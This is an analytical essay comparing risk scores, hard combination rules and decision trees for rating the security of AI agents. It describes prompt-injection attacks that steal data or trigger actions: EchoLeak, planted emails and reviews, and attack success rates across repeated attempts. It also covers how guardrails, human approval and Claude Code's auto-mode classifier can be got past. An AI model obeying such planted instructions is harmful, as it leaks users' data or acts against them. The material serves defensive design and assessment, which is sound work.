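| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Missing logs | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The compromised library shows how averaging can lower the score of a severe problem. An attacker slips malicious code into a library that the agent loads, and takes over the whole machine as soon as the agent starts. Under version 0.5, the factor sum was only 1.0 because the attack barely involves the agent's special abilities, and averaging lowered the base score of 9.3 to 5.0. OWASP wrote at the time that this "correctly moderates" the high base score. Under version 0.8, the same scenario gets 9.7. OWASP also raised the factor ratings, but most of the increase comes from the new formula, which would give 9.4 even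 with the old factor sum of 1.0.

The best-documented score for agents no longer uses a plain average. In version 0.8, low factor ratings can no longer reduce the score of a severe flaw. The ten factors can still offset one another, since half a point for opacity counts the same as half a point for autonomy, and mitigation can still offset the severity of the flaw.

The new formula makes it harder to rank a fleet of agents. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples now rate as Critical and the other three as High, and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent. The examples are serious scenarios with no mitigation, so scores in a real fleet would probably be more spread out. Still, a flaw with a base score of 9.4 can gain only 0.6 points, so it scores nearly the same in a harmless agent as in a dangerous one.

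### Two scores for agent skills

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, propose a Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) that comes closer to the three conditions. A language model reads a skill's files and rates it from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

- instruction fidelity risk (IFR), or how far free text can steer the skill
- data gravity (DG), or how sensitive its data is
- action irreversibility (AI)
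- blast radius (BR), or how many people and systems an attack could harm
- chain amplification (CA), or how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others

The formula is

SARS = (2·IFR + 1.5·DG + 1.5·AI + 2·BR + 2·CA) ÷ 2.7

and dividing by 2.7 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. One of their examples is a skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes matching messages. It gets 3 for IFR because the user's text goes straight into the instruction, 2 for personal data, 3 because deletion is permanent, 1 because the harm stays within one mailbox, and 2 because other skills could make use of the access. The total is 19.5 ÷ 2.7, or 7.2, which is High.

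A skill that only reads, and only touches one user's files, could still be hijacked by any text, read private keys, and enable theft when chained with other skills. It would get 3 for IFR, DG and CA and 0 for the other two, which makes 6.1, or Medium, lower than the inbox cleaner, which can delete mail. A similar set of capabilities made EchoLeak possible. The rubric gives 0 for irreversibility to an agent that only fetches things, but EchoLeak's data left the company when a browser fetched an image.

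On average, SARS separates malicious skills from benign ones. Hossain and colleagues tested it on 78 malicious skills and 22 benign ones. From their published averages, the seven types of malicious skill score between 5.1 and 6.6, and the benign skills score 1.7. This supports using a weighted sum, but it is weaker evidence about honest agents that an attacker might hijack, because the malicious skills in the test were written to do harm.

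The results also depend heavily on the rater. When Hossain and colleagues used four language models to judge the labelled skills, detection rates ranged from 35% to 95% and the average SARS from 1.7 to 5.6. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones might agree more closely. An auditor can always reproduce the arithmetic, but that helps little if the ratings change with the judge.

Hossain and colleagues report SARS and CVSS side by side, along with a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, because merging the two scores into a single number would "hide exactly the divergences that carry the most signal." For example, skills that expose data average 1.8 on CVSS but 5.1 on SARS. Averaging the two would give 3.5, which falls in the Low band.

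Wang and colleagues' tool, SkillTester, runs three groups of security tests on a skill, covering abnormal behaviour, permission limits and the protection of sensitive data. The security score is the plain mean of the three pass rates, so higher is safer. A score of 100 is "Pass", 80 to just below 100 is "Caution", and anything below 80 is "Risky".

A skill that passes every test in the first two groups but only 40% of the tests on sensitive data scores (100 + 100 + 40) ÷ 3 = 80. It is marked "Caution" rather than "Risky", the same label given to a skill that fails one minor test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not account for severity, and they describe the cut-off of 80 as a starting point. The top label requires a mean of 100, which is possible only if every group scores 100. SkillTester therefore already uses a non-compensatory rule to decide which skills are clean,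 and uses an average only to decide how bad the others are.

### Arithmetic on ordered categories

All the ratings that go into AIVSS and SARS are ordinal, meaning they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. On the AIVSS autonomy scale, acting alone in production is worse than acting alone in a sandbox, which is worse than always asking a human. Adding the ratings assumes, without evidence, that these two steps are the same size.

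OWASP's choice of 0.5 for the middle level is a convention, but it can change which agent ranks as riskier. Suppose two agents have the same base score. The first has 0.5 on eight factors and 0 on two, and the second has 1 on three factors and 0 on seven. The sums are 4.0 and 3.0, so the first agent ranks higher. If OWASP had assigned 0.2 to the middle level, the order of the levels would be the same, but the sums would be 1.6 and 3.0 and the second agent would rank higher.

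OWASP recognises part of the problem in version 0.8, where it warns that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 does not represent the same difference in real-world harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells users not to average scores across findings because the result would be meaningless, which rules out the obvious way to give an agent with several flaws a single score. The same reasoning applies inside the formula, which multiplies the sum of ten ordinal ratings by a gap on another ordinal scale. The project is also working on SSVC, a method based on decision trees, to use alongside the score.

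Louis Anthony Cox made a related criticism in a 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* A risk matrix is a grid that combines a category for likelihood with a category for severity. Cox showed that such grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that when likely events tend to be mild and severe ones rare, the ratings can be worse than random. For example, if likelihood and loss are measured from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 counts as high, a risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a loss of 0.6 is high on both, with an expected loss of 0.36. A risk with a likelihood of 0.45 and a loss of 0.95 is high only on loss, yet its expected loss is 0.43. Severity bands discard magnitudes in the same way, although Cox was writing about grids rather than sums.

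Defenders of scoring can reasonably reply that an agent rated at least as high as another on every factor will never come out as safer, whatever positive weights the assessor uses and however the levels are numbered. The numbering matters only when each agent is worse than the other on some factors. Even then, the effect may be small. When Hossain and colleagues recalculated SARS with equal weights, the score for the average skill that corrupts an agent's memory fell only from 6.65 to 6.59.

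But that skill has similar ratings on all five dimensions, so changing the weights could hardly have mattered. A skill rated 3 for IFR and blast radius and 0 elsewhere scores 4.4 with the published weights, while one rated 3 for data gravity and irreversibility and 0 elsewhere scores 3.3. With equal weights, both score 4.0. Assessors most need help with uneven profiles like these, because an agent that is worse on every factor is obviously riskier.

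Defenders of a weighted score can also cite Dawes, who found that simple sums outperformed experts even when nobody had optimised the weights. I think this is their strongest argument against relying on unaided judgement.

This objection is weaker against a combination rule. Such a rule uses only cut-offs, so renumbering the levels doesn't change its result as long as their order stays the same.

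Dawes's studies also had outcomes to check the sums against, such as faculty ratings and survival times, but the scores for agents have no equivalent yet. OWASP set the 0.67 for strong mitigation by consensus and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. Hossain and colleagues call their weights a design choice, and Wang and colleagues expect to revise their cut-offs. Until someone compares these scores with records of which agents attackers exploited, the case for them rests mainly on an analogy with predicting how students and patients will fare.

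## The case for a hard rule on the combination

The case for a hard rule depends mostly on the fact that attackers look for weaknesses and can try again after a failed attempt, whereas the students and patients in Dawes's studies had no reason to look for weaknesses in the formula that rated them.

### Willison's argument

When Willison named the lethal trifecta in June 2025, he also argued that people should avoid it. He reasoned that prompt injection works because models follow instructions wherever they appear. If a web page contains an instruction to email private data to an attacker, he wrote, there is a "very good chance" that the model will follow it.

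Protections against this work only some of the time. A developer can tell the model to ignore instructions in outside text, but the model may behave differently from one run to the next, and an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. Vendors also sell filters, often called guardrails, that screen text for attacks. Willison complains that these vendors almost always advertise a catch rate such as 95%, when "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". A website that stopped 95% of SQL injections would still be open to anyone who found one of the other 5%, and programmers can avoid that risk by using parameterised queries.

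A detection rate is an average over some collection of attacks, usually the vendor's own. An attacker keeps trying until something gets through and then reuses it on other people, so their attacks aren't a random sample from that collection. In October 2025, Willison called 99% a failing grade too, because a motivated attacker will find even an obscure way past a guardrail. He also worried that stacking imperfect protections creates a false sense of security.

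If some injection will eventually succeed, the remaining option is to remove one of the three conditions so that its success does no harm. Willison had collected dozens of demonstrated thefts, and vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually in this way, by closing the outbound channel. People who connect their own tools have no vendor to do that for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging tools into models, makes it easy to combine a mailbox from one supplier with a web browser from another, and nobody may have checked whether the two are safe together. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination of all three conditions entirely.

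The first step of the argument is out of date. Attacks no longer have a "very good chance" of succeeding against the best models, and Willison (2026) accepts that training has made attacks much harder. But the later steps require only that a few attacks still succeed and that attackers can easily try again.

### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. An attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability

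1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter catches 95% of attacks and the model behind it obeys the rest, each attempt has a success probability p of 0.05. Fourteen attempts have about a 51% chance of at least one success, and 60 have about a 95% chance. With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker needs 69 attempts for even odds and 299 for a 95% chance. Dividing p by five therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by about five. That is a real gain when attempts are expensive or likely to be noticed, but sending an email costs almost nothing.

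If the agent has no outbound channel, p is 0 for theft and the formula gives 0 for any number of attempts. Otherwise, a developer can lower p but the attacker chooses n, so a model's good resistance should not offset the combination. The zero result holds only if the developer has found every outbound channel, and the makers of Superhuman AI and Copilot Cowork had each missed one.

Real attempts are not independent. Gray Swan measured how often attackers succeed within a given number of tries. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) includes Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) includes later figures for several other models. The fourth column below applies the formula to each model's single-attempt success rate.

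| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Every measured rate is lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest at 100 attempts. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, 5% of agents would obey any planted email and the other 95% would never obey one. One attempt on a randomly chosen agent would then have a 5% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts on that agent would still be 5%. Any variation of this kind makes the combined rate lower than the formula predicts.

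Repeating the same attack also adds less than it would if the attempts were independent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful injections may be one attack repeated. If an attacker sends one email to 60 employees whose assistants each have a 5% chance of obeying it, three will leak on average. But if all 60 assistants run on the same model, the outcome may be closer to none or all of them leaking.

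Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure makes the next attempt better, so a success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks can be far too low. Willison reports that researchers defeated 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. However, a company that runs its agent centrally can watch all its users for new attacks and block them, which limits how long a successful attack keeps working. Willison likes this feature of OpenAI's defences, though it doesn't protect the first victims.

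The formula illustrates the danger but can't predict it. The measured figures are enough to make the case against Opus 4.5, since an attacker with 100 attempts had a better than even chance of success. They are less decisive against newer models. In a public challenge that Willison described in June 2026, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and all failed. If the attempts were independent, a success rate as low as 0.05% would have produced at least one leak with 95% probability. Willison replied that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through, and that he wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. He is right that the challenge gives no guarantee, but attackers clearly need more attempts than before, and the case for a hard rule now depends more on how bad the worst leak would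 be.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. An agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file, placing an order or editing a setting. Meta intends the rule to last until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. That had not happened by June 2026, when Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

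The rule applies to each session separately because planted text can influence a model for as long as it stays in the context window, which holds everything the model is currently working from. A new session starts with an empty window, so an agent can read the open web in one session and payroll records in the next without breaking the rule. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not act autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must supply "another reliable means of validation".

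Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam message with instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them. The attack works because Email-Bot has all three properties, and Meta describes three forms that would stop it:

- **BC:** Email-Bot processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model.
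- **AC:** Email-Bot reads anyone's mail and sends freely, but has no sensitive data or systems within reach, as in a test environment.
- **AB:** Email-Bot reads everything, but can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The AC form is hardly an inbox assistant any more, so a developer would be choosing between BC and AB, which both require judgement. In an annotated copy of Meta's post, also headed *Agents Rule of Two*, a commenter asks how anyone can separate spam from private mail when both arrive in the same inbox. A trusted friend can also forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account. In the AB form, Email-Bot can still send mail, but Meta counts property C as absent because controls limit where the mail goes. This is more practical than removing the tool, but the verdict then depends on how good the controls are.

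An agent's capabilities can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts as AC, browsing the internet without access to internal systems. It then becomes AB by gaining that access and losing the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the context window may by then contain both planted instructions and internal data, so restoring communication could complete the attack. An agent also keeps property A after it stops browsing, because what it read is still in the context window.

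Saved memory complicates assessing an agent session by session. If an agent writes notes in one session and reads them in the next, the notes can carry a planted instruction into an otherwise clean session. Meta's post doesn't settle whether writing to an agent's own memory counts as changing state. An assessor could address this by treating notes from any session with property A as untrusted input in later sessions.

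### The browser rule behind it

Meta took the name and structure from a rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's developers added the rule to their security guidelines in 2019, and Willison noted its similarity to the trifecta two months before Meta published. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, programmers may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In unsafe languages such as C and C++, some bugs can corrupt a program's memory, and an attacker can use that corruption to take over the program. A program with high privilege can then do a lot of damage.

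Like Willison's argument, the rule is based on the assumption that mistakes will continue. As of March 2019, all but about five of Chromium's 130 public Critical-severity bugs were obviously due to memory corruption. The security team therefore generally refuses any change that combines the three properties, however carefully the code is written. The programmer can instead switch to a safe language, run the code in a sandbox with few privileges, prove cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted business, or convert a complicated input into a very simple format inside a sandbox before passing it on.

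Chromium, a large project, has applied this rule for years, though less strictly than the wording suggests. It makes exceptions for two well-tested components that handle untrusted input at high privilege. It also lists code that breaks the rule, including the networking process on Windows, and prioritizes preventing new violations while it works through the old ones. Chromium acknowledges that the rule keeps developers from shipping some features.

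The analogy between Chromium and agents is imperfect because Chromium's developers can often replace the unsafe part and keep the feature, as they did when they swapped a C++ parser for one written in Rust. In an agent, the unsafe part is the language model, and no safe model exists to replace it, so developers of agents have fewer easy ways to comply. Meta's rule in effect assumes that the model is unsafe and divides privilege into what the agent can reach and what it can do. If a model that reliably refused prompt injections did appear, using it would be like switching to Rust, and the reason for Meta's rule would disappear.

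### Theft, sabotage and unwanted purchases

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's second property adds sensitive systems to private data, and its third adds changes of state to outbound channels. The difference is easiest to see if U stands for untrusted input, P for private data, S for sensitive systems, O for an outbound channel and W for the power to change state:

Willison: U and P and O

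Meta: U and (P or S) and (O or W)

Meta's rule flags four combinations: U-P-O, U-P-W, U-S-O and U-S-W. The first is Willison's lethal trifecta, so Meta's rule flags every agent that Willison's does, plus any agent that matches one of the other three.

Suppose a coding agent reads bug reports from the public and can delete a production database, but cannot send data out. A planted report could make it destroy the database, yet the agent passes Willison's rule. Meta's rule flags it. The same is true of a shopping agent that reads product reviews and can spend from its user's account, since a planted review could make it buy something the user never wanted. In the three-agent example, the combination rule did not flag Z because its order records scored only 4 for private data. If Z can also issue refunds, Meta's rule would flag it for having access to a sensitive system.

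Willison had said the trifecta's one problem was its narrow scope. He liked Meta's rule "*a lot*" because it solved that problem by adding changes of state, and he considered the rule the best practical advice available while defences against prompt injection remained unreliable.

The two rules also treat matching agents differently. Willison tells users to avoid the combination. Meta's rule flags more agents but is more lenient with them, because it lets an agent keep all three properties under supervision. An approval step can lift the flag, so a product team gets credit for its safeguards, as supporters of scoring want. But an agent with a bad approval step can also comply with the rule while remaining dangerous.

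### Harm from two properties

Soon after praising Meta's rule, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the overlap of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe", even though an agent with those two properties can do harm without access to anything private. He saw no neat fix, because an exception for that pair would spoil the simplicity of a rule of two.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. This answers the objection for isolated agents, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". An agent that posts to public websites may hold none of its user's secrets, yet a hijacker could use it to send spam or harass strangers. On Ayzenberg's reading,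 the rule would allow this agent because the user's own security would be intact.

Meta corrected the diagram, replacing "safe" with "lower risk" on the overlaps. The change matters because people may assume that an agent that passes a security rule is ready to launch. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, invented facts, excessive privileges, spam or help given to attackers. It also does not cover less serious results of an injection, such as false information in an answer. Agent Y, which has wide access and weak controls but reads only trusted text, would pass Meta's rule as easily as Willison's. Meta calls the rule a supplement to ordinary security principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

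These replies support a modest version of the rule, in which having all three properties is a good reason to stop an agent, though lacking one is a poor reason to approve it. An assessor who uses the rule this way still needs another method, possibly a score, to evaluate the agents it doesn't stop.

### Approval without reading

Meta itself notes that human approval can fail, as when a user blindly confirms a warning. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work and at one point saw a clearly dangerous command in place of a normal request. Only 143 of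 them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might take more care. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since the article announces an automated replacement for human approval. But even if the real catch rate were several times higher, it would be well below the 95% that Willison considers a failing grade. An assessor should not treat property C as absent just because a user clicks "OK" before each action.

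One remedy is to ask for approval less often and about bigger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, against 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans. Another remedy is to have software do the checking, which is Meta's alternative to human approval. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to just under 90%.

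Auto mode also did well against prompt injection. The testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. The zero success rate for attacks on Opus 5 in browser tests holds only with auto mode on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". If that were true, a hard rule would be out of date for these agents.

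The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Attacks in the Trajectory Labs test succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so most of the resistance came from the models. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the models under test. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, 720 attempts amount to about 72 observations. At the 95% confidence level, 72 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

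Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and still preferred agents without access to harmful data or tools. Nearly three weeks later, he reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. A reader pointed out that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker's website, and Willison agreed. This strengthens the case for removing access, because a sandbox with no passwords and tight limits on network traffic would contain much of the damage from such an attack, even if its designer had only planned for prompt injection.

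## Floors, caps and decision trees

Some assessors use both a score and a hard rule, because the score can rank the agents that the rule allows and the rule can prevent the score from hiding a dangerous combination. They calculate the score in the usual way and then limit it. A floor sets a minimum risk score when a dangerous combination is present, and a cap sets a maximum credit for a defence with a known weakness. Whether these limits change any decision depends on where in the calculation the assessor applies them.

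### How AIRQ scores an agent

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) has both a floor and caps. The security vendor Adversa AI hosts it, with contributors from other companies and from bodies such as OWASP. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) reports AIRQ scores for 100 agents. AIRQ involves no hands-on testing, so the headline of SecurityWeek's *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked* is misleading. An automated pipeline gathers vendor documents, published flaws and outside research, then scores each product in its default configuration. People review the results it flags and approve the final list.

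The attack surface, A, measures how easily an attacker could take control of the agent. It covers ten factors, such as external data, memory and tool execution, each rated from 0 to 4. Published evidence against that particular product adds a penalty, from 0.5 for an attack that exists only in theory to 2 for a serious published flaw, and no factor can exceed 5. A is twice the weighted average, with a minimum of 1:

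A = 2 × (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀a₁₀)

AIRQ's weights range from 15% for tool execution down to 7% for output processing, although output processing includes the image and link channels that made EchoLeak possible. A weighted sum like this can easily understate the lethal trifecta, so AIRQ needs a floor.

The blast radius, B, runs from 1 to 10 and measures how much damage a hijacked agent could do with its access to code, files, networks, credentials and so on. The defence score, D, runs from 0 to 15. It adds up ratings of 0 to 3 for input filters, isolation, action controls, output filters and monitoring. Adversa AI combines the three numbers as follows:

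AIRQ = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

Unlike with most risk scores, a higher score is better here. The score is meant to express "risk appetite", or how much capability an organisation can take on given the agent's defences. A D of 7 counts as adequate and makes the composite equal to B, whatever A is. A larger attack surface lowers the composite when D is below 7 and raises it when D is above 7.

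Because B multiplies everything else, if two agents have the same A and D, the one that could do more damage gets the better score. Adversa AI's example of near-minimum risk is a code completion tool with no shell, no file writes and no web access. If A and B are both 1, the tool scores 1.19 even with all 15 defence points, which puts it in AIRQ's critical risk band, for scores below 3.

Real products show the same effect. Adversa AI's *Cleric Agent Security Risks* gives Cleric, an agent that investigates outages and is read-only by default, a D of 8 and a composite of 4.42. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* gives the coding agent a D of only 3 and a much larger attack surface, 7.96 against 4.8, yet its composite is 4.38. Claude Code's higher blast radius, 6.75 against 4.13, brings the two composites almost level. Adversa AI advises comparing agents only within the same class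 and quadrant, which would rule out this comparison. Even so, a buyer comparing the agents' safety should use the three separate scores and ignore the composite.

### What the floor changes

If an agent meets all three conditions, Adversa AI raises its A to 4.8 unless the weighted result is already higher. The floor depends only on whether the conditions are present. Good defences don't remove it, because AIRQ counts them under D instead. So far this is a combination rule like Willison's.

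But the floor is too low to have much effect. An A of 4.8 falls in the medium band, which runs from 3 to 5, so the floor changes an agent's band only if its weighted result was below 3. AIRQ also sorts agents into four quadrants, divided at an A of 5 and a D of 7, so an agent at 4.8 is on the low side for attack surface. It is classed as a "Tight Operator" if its defences are adequate and a "Humble Provider" if they aren't. Adversa AI says Humble Providers have the "lowest risk posture by construction".

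Adversa AI deliberately placed the line just above the floor to mark exposure beyond the trifecta. An earlier version of AIRQ had a floor of 6.0. When Adversa AI changed the divisor in the formula for A from 4 to 5, it scaled the floor down in proportion.

The floor's effect on the composite is also small and can go in the wrong direction. The table compares three invented agents with Cleric and with Spacelift, an agent that deploys cloud infrastructure. Adversa AI's *Spacelift Agent Security Risks* and the Cleric profile list the factor ratings needed to calculate A before the floor is applied, assuming no evidence penalties.

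| Agent | B | D | A before floor | Composite before floor | Composite with A at 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, no defences | 6 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.37 | 3.06 |
| Invented, adequate defences | 6 | 7 | 3.9 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Invented, good defences | 6 | 9 | 3.9 | 6.75 | 6.84 |
| Cleric | 4.13 | 8 | 4.04 | 4.39 | 4.42 |
| Spacelift | 6.75 | 8 | 4.32 | 7.20 | 7.22 |

The undefended agent loses 0.31 points and stays in the high-risk band. The agent with a D of 7 doesn't move, and the three with better defences improve. Finding that Spacelift has the lethal trifecta makes its score slightly better. AIRQ's published bands class 7.22 as minimal risk, although on Spacelift's page Adversa AI labels that score medium and describes higher composites as riskier.

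The evidence penalties have the same problem. Suppose an agent scores 6 on A, 6 on B and 9 on D, and researchers then publish a serious attack through its external data. The penalty raises A to 6.56, which improves the composite from 6.94 to 6.97 unless the assessor also marks down a defence.

The published results also show that the floor affects at most 49 of the 100 agents. Neelou and colleagues classify 33 agents as Tight Operators and 16 as Humble Providers, the two classes with an A below 5. All but two of the 100 meet all three conditions for the floor, so at least 47 of these 49 have an A of 4.8 or more but less than 5. A few may have reached 4.8 without the floor, but the range is so narrow that the floor probably raised most of them to 4.8. Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks* also lists an A of exactly 4.8.

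For nearly half the list, then, A hardly distinguishes one agent from another. This also makes one of the report's main findings sensitive to where the line is drawn. Neelou and colleagues conclude that only 11% of agents are "Fortified Leaders", which combine broad capability with adequate defences. If the line were at 4.8 instead of 5, nearly all the Tight Operators would join them and the figure would be between 42% and 44%. A floor can only raise a score, so without it Spacelift would be further below the line, at 4.32. Neelou and colleagues nevertheless write that several infrastructure tools miss the top quadrant on a "technicality" because the floor holds them just below the line.

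AIRQ's floor therefore doesn't override the result, because it raises one input and the rest of the formula can shrink or reverse the effect, much as the mitigation factor in AIVSS can undo that system's floor. To override the result, an assessor has to limit the final number or the decision itself, as the veto in ELECTRE does. Adversa AI could, for example, bar any agent with all three conditions from a rating better than medium. That rule would apply to 98 of its 100 agents, so it would be little help in choosing among them.

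### Caps on defences

AIRQ's caps have more effect. An approval system gets at most 1 out of 3 for action controls if a user can bypass it in one step, such as with a command or an "always allow" button. The same cap applies if the system permanently exempts a type of command once a user has approved it. Precise permissions and detailed rules cannot raise the score above the cap.

Suppose an agent has an A of 4.8, a B of 6 and a D of 8, including 3 points for action controls. If the assessor discovers a one-step bypass, D falls to 6, the composite drops from 6.42 to 5.58, and the agent moves from Tight Operator to Humble Provider. The drop in the composite is nearly three times the largest change in the table above, and discovering a bypass always moves the score in the right direction.

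The cap doesn't account for careless human approval, which was common in Anthropic's experiment. An approval system with no bypass could still get full marks from AIRQ even if its users approve nearly everything with little scrutiny.

A separate set of caps depends on the evidence for each defence:

- 3 points require public evidence, such as independent research or code that outsiders can inspect.
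- 2 points require vendor documentation with technical details.
- 1 point is the limit if the assessor can only infer the defence from the product's design.
- Without any evidence, the defence gets 0.

These caps address the worry that AIVSS gives too much credit to safeguards that might fail. They matter in practice because Neelou and colleagues found public evidence for only 17% of the defence points they awarded. The caps penalise vendors that keep strong defences secret, which Adversa AI accepts as a way to encourage openness.

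The caps are still fairly generous. A vendor that documents all five defences in enough detail can get 2 points for each, giving a D of 10, even if no outsider has tested them. That is well above the 7 that counts as adequate, and at that score a larger attack surface improves the composite.

Each cap also limits only one part of D, and the other parts can compensate. An agent with 2 points each for input filters, isolation and action controls, 1 for monitoring and 0 for output filters reaches 7. Its defences would count as adequate under AIRQ even though nothing checks what it sends out. Neelou and colleagues identify the outbound channel as the condition that an operator can actually close, and output filters as the weakest defence across the 100 agents. A minimum score for output filters would fit that finding better than a minimum total.

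### SSVC

A decision tree has no total for a good score to raise. The analyst answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. The best-known tree in software security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, and the agency began developing its own version the following year. CISA (2022) sets out that version, which has four questions:

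- **Exploitation:** Is there no known attack, a public demonstration or well-known method, or active use by attackers?
- **Automatable:** Can an attacker reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting the flaw?
- **Technical impact:** Does the attacker get partial or total control of the affected component, or see all of its information?
- **Mission and well-being:** Is the importance of the affected system low, medium or high, considering both the essential work that depends on it and the possible harm to the public?

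The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the usual schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

EchoLeak shows how the tree works. CISA's answers to the first three questions were no known exploitation, automatable and total impact. Suppose Copilot supports essential work at several government agencies without being essential itself, and a leak would do little harm to the public. Mission and well-being is then medium, and the decision is Track. This part of CISA's tree gives the decision for any flaw that is automatable and has total impact:

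| Exploitation | Low mission and well-being | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public demonstration | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | Attend | Act | Act |

The Track decision is consistent with Microsoft's CVSS score of 9.3 for EchoLeak, because CVSS measures severity and SSVC recommends how quickly to respond. If attackers had started using EchoLeak, its severity would have been the same, but the decision in this example would have jumped from Track to Act.

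The tree is non-compensatory at the top, because a flaw that nobody is exploiting can't reach Act, however severe it is. Only four of the tree's 36 paths lead to Act. Besides active exploitation, those four require a medium or high rating for mission and well-being and the worst answer to at least two of the last three questions. CISA also records whether a fix or workaround exists, but that doesn't change the priority.

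A tree still has sharp boundaries. If an analyst rates EchoLeak high instead of medium on mission and well-being, the decision goes from Track to Attend, skipping a level. Analysts also can't answer "unknown". CISA tells them to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which makes the tree easy to complete, but the result may not show that an answer was a guess.

There is little evidence on how well SSVC works. CISA credits it with improving the agency's priorities but offers no figures. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) applies SSVC to a remotely exploitable flaw, CVE-2018-0151, and concludes that well-prompted language models can automate the decisions. That example concerns how easily a model can follow the tree, not whether following it prevents break-ins. SSVC also makes no checkable forecast, because its exploitation question covers only known attacks and methods.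 Defenders who want a forecast can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), defenders often combine EPSS with CVSS and other data.

### A tree for agents

OWASP plans to use SSVC alongside AIVSS, but a decision tree for agents would need different outcomes, such as approve, restrict or refuse. SSVC starts with a known flaw and helps decide how soon to fix it. The three conditions usually come from an agent's ordinary design, so there may be no patch to schedule.

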